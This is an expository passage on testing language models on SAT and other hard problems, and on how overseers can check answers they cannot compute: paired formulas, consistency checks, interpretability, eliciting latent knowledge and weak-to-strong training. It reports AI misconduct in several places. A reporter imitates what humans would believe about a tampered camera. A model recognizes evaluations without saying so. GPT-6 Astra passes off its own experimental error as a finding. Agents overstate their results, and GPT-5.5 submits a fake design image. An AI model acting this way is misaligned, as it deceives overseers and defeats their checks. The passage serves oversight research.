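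A written search is better evidence than a bare answer because a reader can check each step, but R1's searches were often faulty. It sometimes overlooked a clause, or kept a variable's value after backtracking past the point where it had set it. It also gave up before covering every case and declared satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. Its search was less orderly on menus than on formulas.

The formulas were also tiny. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, so these results show whether a model can carry out a short search correctly, not how it performs on an intractable problem. Still, R1 could use at most 32,000 reasoning tokens, about 31 per assignment, so it could hardly have written out a check of all 1,024.

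### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

Zhang and colleagues, whose SAT study supplied the easy-hard-easy curve for MiniSat, tested 12 models on larger formulas, using more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas in all. On formulas with 75 variables, most models were right nearly every time at a density of 3.5, but the accuracy of most fell toward zero at densities of 5 and above. This happened because most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, which was true of all the formulas at 3.5 but almost none at 5. Only GPT-5 and o1, another reasoning model, stayed well above the rest at high densities.

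To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues built pairs. They took an unsatisfiable formula with a density between 3.5 and 4 and made up to three small edits, such as negating a literal or deleting a clause, until MiniSat found it satisfiable. NeuroSAT's designers had paired their training formulas for the same reason. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both formulas correctly:

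$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}A_iB_i,$$

where M is the number of pairs, $A_i$ is 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and 0 otherwise, and $B_i$ is the same for the unsatisfiable one. The table shows how some simple strategies would score:

| Strategy | Accuracy at density 3.5, unpaired | Accuracy on pairs | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
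| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right on every satisfiable formula and 60% of the others | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On formulas with five or ten variables, the models' ADR was close to 100%. At 25 variables, models without long reasoning typically scored below 20%. That is worse than tossing a coin, which means they gave the same answer to both formulas in most pairs. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. The 35% must leave out the unfinished runs, since counting them as failures would cap the score at about 20%. Conventional solvers need a fraction of a second for formulas of this size.

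ADR can also make a model look worse than it is, because it requires two correct answers. On graph-coloring problems, GPT-5 had 77% accuracy and 60% ADR. A model that is right 77% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get both answers right 59% of the time. The difference is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that ordinary measures overstate reasoning.

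The decline came later on 2-SAT. Several reasoning models, including GPT-5, kept a very high ADR at 50 variables, although Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than ten variables. This fits the theory, since polynomially many steps are enough for 2-SAT. The support is weak, though, because 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at a much lower density, so hard ones are much shorter.

### The same problem in other forms

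Zhang and colleagues also translated their formulas into two other problems with the same answers. One was vertex cover, which asks whether some set of k nodes in a graph touches every edge. The other was a puzzle about packing objects into a three-dimensional space. They report that most models gave the same answer to a formula and its translation more than 80% of the time. Across all models, the rate of agreement was 75.3% for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. They describe this consistency as evidence of stable decision rules.

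Stable rules may still be bad. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with itself every time, and one that answers "yes" to a random 90% of questions, regardless of their content, agrees with itself 82% of the time. Most of the 12 models had a strong bias toward "satisfiable", so that bias alone could produce agreement at the reported level.

GPT-5 provides a stronger test because it did best on formulas. At 25 variables, its ADR fell from 79% on formulas to about 27% on vertex cover, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. So its skill did not transfer to an equivalent problem. Part of the drop may come from size, because the standard translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 95 clauses into a graph with 335 nodes.

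### Hard for a solver, hard for a model

If a model's written reasoning worked like a solver's search, it should fail on the formulas that are hard for solvers. Verma tested this with Tseitin formulas, which are built from graphs. Each edge is a variable, and each node requires the number of true edges meeting there to be either odd or even. Adding up these numbers over all nodes counts every true edge twice, so the total must be even. If the requirements imply an odd total, the formula is unsatisfiable.

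This argument takes three sentences and works for any graph, and Gaussian elimination also finds the contradiction quickly. But the solver Glucose works by combining clauses, and refutations of this type are always exponentially long on well-connected graphs, while short ones exist on graphs shaped like a ladder. Verma compared formulas built from the two kinds of graph, matched for size and with nearly the same density. On the largest formulas, with about 60 variables, Glucose ran into 51 times as many contradictions during its search on the well-connected graphs as on the ladders.

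The language models received smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables. The table shows how often they were right:

| Formula | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Well-connected graph, hard for Glucose | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder graph, easy for Glucose | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable, density 6, very easy for Glucose | 27% | 0% | 2% |

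Mistral gave no usable answer to 58% of the satisfiable formulas. Llama 4 did better on the formulas that were harder for Glucose, while the other two did worse. All three did badly on the dense random formulas, which even the simple density rule would classify correctly. The pattern in the table is closer to a bias toward answering "satisfiable" than to any kind of search.

Llama 3.3's accuracy depended more on a formula's wording than on its difficulty. The model correctly classified five standard formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%, probably because it had recognized the familiar text of the originals.

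These three models reasoned only briefly. Verma also tested a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. It was right on all the satisfiable formulas. On the dense random formulas, it used up its limit every time it gave an answer, and it was right only 3.6% of the time. A likely reason is that these formulas have no solution at which a search could stop early. R1 had also written at length about dense formulas, trying one approach after another before concluding that there was no solution.

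Newer models can handle larger problems. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a test of logic proofs, Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on the longer problems, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest. Writing more does not fully explain the improvement. On the Chinese puzzles in *HyperLogic* (2026), the two most accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, typically wrote about 22,000 and 16,000 tokens per puzzle, while the less accurate GLM-5.3 wrote about 53,000. No one seems to have repeated the paired SAT test on the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far beyond 25 variables they would get.

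### Writing code and calling a solver

A model can pass the search to a solver instead of carrying it out in writing. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menu puzzles into formulas, which they then gave to the SAT solver MiniSat. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density. This approach largely avoids the errors that arise in long chains of written steps, because the solver does not omit a clause by mistake.

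The translation can still go wrong. Hazra and colleagues note that a simple program could have translated the menus, which followed a fixed template, whereas ordinary language is often ambiguous. If a model gets one clause wrong, the solver gives a correct answer to a different question. Anyone can check an assignment against the original puzzle, but if the answer is "unsatisfiable", even a complete proof shows only that the mistranslated formula has no solution.

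A model can also write its own solver. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026), Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues tested 12 models on 12 NP-complete problems, each paired with a similar problem in P. For example, they paired coloring a graph with three colors with coloring it with two. The models wrote Python programs, which had to pass every test case. They succeeded on 35.4% of the statements of NP-complete problems and 63.8% of the statements of problems in P. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% and 94.4%, respectively.

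Intractability explains little of this gap. The researchers ran their own reference programs on every test, so exact methods could solve them all. Raising the time limit tenfold increased the models' success rate on the NP-complete problems by only 3.4 percentage points. Of the failed test cases on these problems, 44% were crashes, often because the code was incomplete or malformed, 33% were wrong answers, and 23% were timeouts. A model that could run and correct its program would avoid many of the crashes. Wrong answers are harder to notice, for example when a program uses a fast greedy method that misses the best solution.

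The scores also understate how well these models solve problems described in the ordinary way, because another model had rewritten the problems to make a panel of four models fail. The rewriting lowered accuracy from 61% to 42% on the NP-complete problems and from 86% to 56% on the problems in P, so part of the models' success on the original versions seems to have come from recognizing textbook problems.

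Some instances are too hard for the solver itself. Glucose ran into 7 contradictions on a pigeonhole formula with 12 variables and 7,100 on one with 56, and theory predicts exponential growth for any solver that only combines clauses. A language model could help by recognizing the pigeonhole problem and counting the pigeons and holes, or by choosing Gaussian elimination for a Tseitin formula. But a model with tools is still an algorithm, so the limits that apply to all algorithms apply to it too.

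## How can errors be found when nobody can compute the answer?

Suppose a model labels a formula unsatisfiable without giving a proof, and no solver can finish running on the formula. Nobody can check the answer directly, but a tester can ask the model about a second formula whose correct answer has a known relationship to the first formula's. If the model's two answers violate that relationship, at least one is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to obtain.

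### Three checks on one formula

Take the three-clause formula from the beginning again:

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land (x \lor \lnot y).$$

An invariance check changes something that cannot affect the answer. Renaming x to p and y to q and moving the last clause to the front gives

$$(p \lor \lnot q) \land (p \lor q) \land (\lnot p \lor q),$$

so a model that calls only one of these formulas satisfiable has made a mistake.

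A monotonicity check uses the fact that adding a clause can rule out satisfying assignments but never create new ones. If a model calls the three-clause formula unsatisfiable, then calls it satisfiable after (¬x ∨ ¬y) is added, the answers conflict, and in this case both are wrong. Answering "satisfiable" both times passes the check, although the longer formula has no solution.

The last check translates the formula into a graph problem. The graph has a node for each of the six literals in the clauses. Lines connect the two literals of each clause, every x to every ¬x, and every y to every ¬y. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has three nodes with no line between any two of them, because three such nodes provide one literal from each clause, and those literals can all be true together. Choosing x, y and x from the three clauses works. A model should therefore give the same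 answer for the formula and the graph.

A predictor that always outputs "satisfiable" passes all three checks on every formula. NeuroSAT passes the renaming and reordering checks by design, yet it misclassified 15% of formulas with 40 variables. The clause density rule also passes those two checks, but it can fail the monotonicity check. For a formula with 10 variables and 43 clauses, the density is 4.3 and the rule predicts "unsatisfiable". Adding a clause on three new variables lowers the density to 44/13, or about 3.4, and the prediction changes to "satisfiable", even though adding a clause cannot make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

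### Inconsistencies in strong models

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models that are better at a task than the people evaluating them. Its clearest example is the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. No human can reliably grade these ratings, but any amateur knows that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the value of the position. On 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

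Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures with an algorithm that evolves positions to maximize the disagreement as they did with random sampling. A deliberate search can therefore find many failures even when the failure rate on random inputs is low.

They also ran a monotonicity check on bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. In forecasting, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs. Prompting the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between paraphrases of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

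In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent models also make fewer mistakes. They ran ten checks on forecasts of events whose outcomes they knew. Overall inconsistency had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.85 with forecasting error, depending on the questions and the measure. For single checks, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.92. Part of the correlation may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes three of the ten checks, much as always answering "satisfiable" can pass consistency checks for SAT.

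Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, applied invariance checks to logical entailment. They gave six models, none of them among the newest, 3,091 pairs of equivalent puzzles with the possible answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Reorganizing the premises, for instance by reordering or repeating them, changed the answer in 16% of pairs on average. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols changed it in 33%, and rewriting the conclusion in an equivalent form, for instance by adding "or five times five equals one", changed it in 34%. An audit of 360 of these conflicts attributed only five to errors in translating the puzzles or reading the answers. Some of the others may be due to random variation, which Fluri and colleagues saw in OpenAI's models even at the most deterministic setting.

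Zhou and colleagues knew the correct answers, so their results also show how many errors the checks missed. The last column of the table follows from the others:

| Model | Original version right | Both right | Same wrong answer | Different answers | Right when answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 16.4% | 26.8% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% | 77% |
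| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 29.4% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 72% |

The checks exposed 62% of the GPT-5.2 answer pairs that contained a mistake, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. Agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are correct. Matching pairs were right 78% of the time, hardly better than the 73% for a single answer.

### Planting questions with known answers

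To expose a model that always answers "satisfiable", a tester needs at least one formula known to be unsatisfiable. The paired formulas used to test language models on SAT serve this purpose, but a solver had to label them. The tester can instead build formulas around a chosen solution or contradiction, whose answers are then known without a solver, and mix them with the real questions.

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists ways to change a formula with a known answer and still know the answer without running a solver again. The three-clause formula is true when x and y are both true. It stays satisfiable if we add or delete literals, as long as each clause keeps a literal that this assignment makes true. For example, (x ∨ y) can shrink to x, but (¬x ∨ y) must keep its y. The four-clause version stays unsatisfiable if we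 add any clauses, or if we delete literals without emptying a clause.

If a model is right about 300 planted formulas in a row, its error rate on formulas of that kind is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. This result applies to the real questions only if the model is as reliable on those, and it may not be.

Planted formulas can contain clues that natural ones lack, such as traces left by building a formula around a solution, or the three contradictions that NeuroUNSAT learned to spot. A tester can look for such clues by checking whether a simple program can tell planted formulas from natural ones. If it can, a good score on the planted formulas means little. Even if it can't, there may be clues that the program missed.

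Unless NP = coNP, any fast procedure for planting formulas must leave some out, possibly including the ones people actually want solved. This follows from the theorem of Yehuda and colleagues, because such a procedure is a label generator.

Finally, a language model may recognize that it is being tested, and it might then behave differently on planted questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. When the researchers used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized the evaluation, although its output did not mention this.

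### When repeated answers agree

Another option is to ask the same question many times. Let θ be the probability that a model answers a particular formula correctly. If its answers to that formula vary independently, the probability that k of them are all wrong is $(1-\theta)^k$. Across all formulas, the share with k wrong answers is the average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^k\big].$$

Suppose θ, the chance that an answer to a given formula is right, is 0.8 for every formula. Then ten answers to the same formula are all wrong for about one formula in ten million. If θ is instead 1 for 80% of formulas and 0 for the rest, a single answer is still right 80% of the time, but all ten are wrong for one formula in five. The ten answers always agree, so the tester sees no sign of the errors.

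We should expect the second case when the answers share a heuristic. They all come from the same weights, and if those weights make "satisfiable" the likelier answer whenever clause density is low, asking again will not change that. Repetition exposes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so the ten-answer rule in the termination study could catch only those.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Most of the 12 language models tested on random SAT formulas were biased toward answering "satisfiable", so a majority could easily agree on the wrong answer for an unsatisfiable formula.

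### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Behavioral tests can suggest which rule a network uses, as when Lowry-Duda gave a model only the remainders for 2 and 3. Examining the network's internal computations is more direct. Researchers have decoded satisfying assignments from NeuroSAT's vectors, but this did not reveal how the network finds them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's whole procedure.

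In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) did this for a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and at most five variables. The transformer classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

The first layer combines information about both literals of each clause at the position of the second literal, in effect turning a string of symbols into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 of 512 neurons determine the answer. Each tends to become active when certain of the 32 possible assignments to the five variables satisfy the formula. Strong activity in any one of these neurons is enough for the network to answer "satisfiable".

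The network therefore tries all the assignments at once, even though 2-SAT has an efficient algorithm. This exhaustive search works for five variables, but for 20 it would have to cover more than a million assignments.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They compared each intermediate result it predicts with the network's actual internal state, and they replaced parts of the network with the predicted results to see whether the final answer changed. They also tried two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one treats a neuron as active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow some assignments to reduce a neuron's activity. The table shows how often each description was wrong, as upper limits of 95% confidence intervals:

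| What the description predicts | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The network's final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description predicts the answer better but the internal state worse, so testing only the answers would have favored the less accurate account of the neurons. The strength of a neuron's activity also matters. When Palumbo and colleagues put the predicted on-or-off values back into the network, they had to amplify the active neurons. Without this step, the final answer changed on 13% to 25% of formulas.

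Even this explanation would not help much in finding the network's errors. The simple description disagrees with the network on about 0.3% of formulas. The network is wrong on 0.24%, so a perfect 2-SAT solver would match it about equally well. The description therefore explains why the network is usually right, but not why it makes its rare mistakes.

### Interpretability in frontier models

The 2-SAT network has only about 400,000 weights, judging by its dimensions, while the largest language models have trillions. It also accepts only one kind of formula in one fixed format, and its designers already knew how to solve the problem.

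The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain large models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team found a complete account of a model's mechanisms hard to obtain, and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

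Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. But someone can know what individual neurons respond to without knowing the algorithm. In the 2-SAT network, even a list of the relevant assignments for every important neuron was often not enough to predict which neurons would be active.

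Lindsey argues that looking inside models is becoming more urgent because their written reasoning may become a less useful guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress than attempts at complete explanations. In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one language model describes a pattern of activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team judged in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

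## Does training on checkable cases carry over to uncheckable ones?

An overseer, the person or system that scores a model's answers, can reward correct answers only when it can recognize them. For SAT, these may be answers about formulas small enough for a solver, and for program termination, answers about programs that somebody has proved to stop or to run forever. An overseer that trains a model on these cases can rely on it for the rest only if the model has learned a rule that stays correct beyond them.

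The labels alone cannot ensure that training carries over to uncheckable cases. If the overseer cannot label $m$ yes-or-no questions, $2^m$ functions match every label and differ only on those questions. With 20 such questions, that is more than a million functions. Which one a network learns depends on its design, its starting weights and how it is trained.

### What is true and what people would believe

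*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two such functions with an imaginary example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of devices that people don't know how to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

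The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, called the reporter, to the network to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure what happened.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score on these scenes. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and answers with that. In simple scenes people believe the truth, so the two reporters always agree. If a plan is too complicated for people to follow, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks convincing.

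Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the training scenes, equally often for both answers. A reporter that knows only the truth can then do no better than an average loss of

$$-0.98\ln 0.98-0.02\ln 0.02\approx 0.10,$$

while a reporter that reproduces people's mistakes can get close to zero.

Christiano and colleagues try several ways of improving the labels and find a counterexample to each. In one version, a person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching, then labels the scene. A reporter that imitates the watcher makes mistakes in training, but one that imitates the most careful reasoning a person could do, checking for every trick anyone might think of, still gets a perfect score.

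In another version, AI assistants first teach people more about the world, for example through debate. The predictor may still have learned something, such as an obscure way to corrupt a computer's memory, that the assistants could teach only by using far more computation than training the predictor took. In a third version, people adopt whatever picture of the world gives the best predictions. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to label the scenes.

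Whatever the source of the labels, a network that reproduces the labeling procedure always gets a perfect training score, so more labels from the same procedure cannot give a better score to a network that answers correctly where the procedure is wrong. For example, if programs that run past a time limit are labeled as never halting, training favors a network that predicts whether a program halts within the limit over one that predicts whether it ever halts.

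One reply is that the truth may be easier to learn, because the predictor has already inferred what happened, and translating this into an answer might take less computation than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but nothing guarantees it. If the predictor represents the world very differently from people, the translation could take more computation than the simulation.

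The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses other researchers' proposals for changing the training objective. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks a situation that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and answers as if that situation were real.

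These counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but how often it does so in real networks is a question for experiments. Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case in which it goes wrong, however unlikely. They chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning.

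The vault example also assumes that the network's internal state contains the right answer, which may be false when the target is intractable. Even a perfect translation of NeuroSAT's internal state would often reveal only that the network had not found a satisfying assignment. A wrong output may come from a network that has the right answer internally or from one that never found it. These are separate problems for an overseer, and either can occur in a network that gets every checkable case right.

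### Easy examples, hard tests

Language models do quite well on hard questions after seeing only easy examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on four question sets, which included school and college science, arithmetic word problems and trivia. They sorted the questions by six measures of how hard they are for people, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on smaller models.

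Their main model was Llama-2-70B, from 2023. They gave it a hard test after showing it no examples, easy examples or hard examples, and calculated the share of the possible gain that the easy examples provided:

$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{None}}{\text{Hard}-\text{None}}.$$

If the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples produce 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. In most of the experiments, this share was between 70% and 100%, even when the model was given only eight or ten examples.

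The share fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. But easy examples can be the better choice if hard ones are difficult to label. Hase and colleagues simulated labeling errors that were twice as common on hard questions as on easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels were wrong, easy examples led to higher scores on the hard test than hard examples did.

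Ten school questions cannot teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, its initial training on a large amount of text. They could not rule out that this text included the test questions. They warn that their results may not extend to questions nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones, because they needed the correct answers to score the model.

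In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. They used 12,500 competition mathematics problems, rated 1 to 5 for difficulty, and gave their models solutions only for levels 1 to 3. One model learned to write solutions. Another, the evaluator, learned to judge whether each step and the final answer were correct, and then scored solutions to problems at every level.

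The ability to write solutions carried over fairly well even without the evaluator. On 500 test problems, a model with 34 billion weights got 32.2% right on its first attempt after training on the easy levels, compared with 35.4% after training on all five. Taking the most common of 256 answers gave models of this size an accuracy of at most 46.0% after easy training. Using the evaluator to choose among 1,024 answers gave 52.5%, although some of that gain may come from the larger number of answers.

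Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. With human supervision only on the easy problems, a model with 7 billion weights reached 34.0%. They report that such training can do better than rewarding correct final answers on problems from all five levels. These scores cover the whole test, and about 45% of its problems are from the easy levels, judging by the proportions in the full collection. But they found that evaluators helped most on levels 4 and 5.

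The method assumes that evaluating a solution is easier than finding one. That holds for satisfiable formulas, but an unsatisfiable formula may have no proof short enough to write down, in which case an evaluator trained on short proofs would have nothing to evaluate.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In the experiments on easy examples, the labels were mostly correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when they are not. A small model played the part of the overseer. The researchers trained it on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on the result, including the mistakes. They compared this student with a copy of the larger model that had trained on correct labels:

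$$\text{Performance Gap Recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

A student that copied its teacher exactly would score zero, but most students scored higher. On language tasks, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and came close to matching GPT-3.5. This required an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagrees. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

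GPT-4 did not simply imitate a weak overseer, but Burns and colleagues themselves explained why future models might. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may reproduce human errors much more easily than GPT-4 reproduced those of a small network. Hase and colleagues added that a weak teacher is too low a baseline, because a large model may already outperform it without extra training, as happened in their experiments.

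Some later work is theoretical. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least as much as the two disagree. The result extends an earlier one for squared error, which has a geometric explanation.

Picture each function as a point, and let the squared distance between two points be the average squared difference between the functions' outputs. The functions that the student can represent form a region. Training on the teacher's labels takes the student to s, the point in this region nearest to the teacher w. If the region contains the correct function f and is convex, meaning that it includes the straight line between any two of its points, then

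$$\|f-s\|^2\le\|f-w\|^2-\|s-w\|^2.$$

From left to right, the terms are the student's error, the teacher's error and their disagreement.

The guarantee is useless if the student can represent the teacher's function exactly. Training then ends at s = w, where the disagreement is zero and the student has copied every mistake, much like a human simulator. The 2025 paper therefore recommends against training for too long on weak labels, and it identifies the teacher's quality as one of the main limits on the student.

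When the target is intractable, no network of practical size can represent the correct function on all large instances, so f lies outside the region and the proof does not apply. The student may still outperform its teacher, but this theorem is no reason to expect it.

In all of the experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions. "Hard" meant hard for a school student, a competition entrant or a smaller model, and the larger model may have learned much of what it needed in pretraining. These experiments are good evidence that a few easy examples can bring out knowledge a model already has, but they barely test whether it can go beyond its training data.

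### What happens on intractable targets

Many networks trained on intractable targets started from random weights, so any success outside the training range had to come from the rule they learned. Some succeeded: NeuroSAT on formulas larger than those in its training data, the Lyapunov transformers on systems whose answers nobody knew, and the temporal-logic transformer on formulas that its label generator could not solve in time.

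Other networks, including some trained on targets that are easy to compute, failed when the inputs changed. BERT failed on SimpleLogic puzzles from a sampler not used in its training, T5 failed on logic problems with more variables, and the Collatz networks failed on longer loops.

One difference is that the successful networks produced solutions that a checker could confirm, so researchers could give them several attempts and tolerate many failures. The unsuccessful networks mostly gave a single answer with nothing to support it. Checkable solutions make failures easier to detect, but they do not in themselves make a rule carry over. The integration model's answers were just as easy to check, and it still failed on simple sums.

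Another difference is whether the network can do more computation on larger instances. NeuroSAT solved more of the large formulas when it ran for more rounds. Hase and colleagues cite similar findings from 2021 and 2022, in which networks that could repeat a learned step handled problems needing more steps than any in training. But more computation is not always enough, and they also cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 struggled with extra steps even when it wrote out its reasoning.

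The training data also matters. NeuroSAT's architecture learned to search for solutions when trained on one set of formulas, but only to spot planted patterns when trained on another. Apart from the two NeuroSAT comparisons, the successes and failures differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

Answers without short certificates are harder to study. For unsatisfiable formulas that solvers can't decide, researchers would have to rely mostly on planted contradictions, and a network might recognize those but miss others. Overseers most need to know about this case, but there is almost no direct evidence on it.

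### Work that only people can judge

Much ordinary work has no automatic checker either, but experts can usually tell whether it is good, so it can be used to test whether skills carry over from tasks with clear scores to tasks that require judgment. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

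Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 of these tasks in October 2026. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. By then, Epoch had dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

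GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This mistake would have been easy to miss in a finished report.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly on work that people have to judge.

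On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These results come from one organization's small set of tasks. A score of 65% also does not mean that 65% of the work is done, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. But a model that prefers its own output would reward its existing faults if it graded its own work, or a copy's, during training.

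Greater ability may not reduce models' bias toward their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so. Models can also overstate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will claim to have done better.

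An AI judge may also lack the skills to inspect the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an image that GPT-5.5 submitted for a 3D design project. A judge had to open the project file and examine the geometry to discover that the image was fake. A judge that could not use the design software would see only a convincing picture, like the people watching the diamond on camera.

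## Can checking a proof replace knowing the answer?

An overseer that cannot compute an answer can still reward a network for producing evidence that a checker accepts. How well this works depends on the answer.

### What can certify each answer

| Answer | What can certify it | How long the certificate may be |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is satisfiable | A satisfying assignment | One value per variable |
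| The formula is unsatisfiable | A refutation | Exponentially long in some standard systems |
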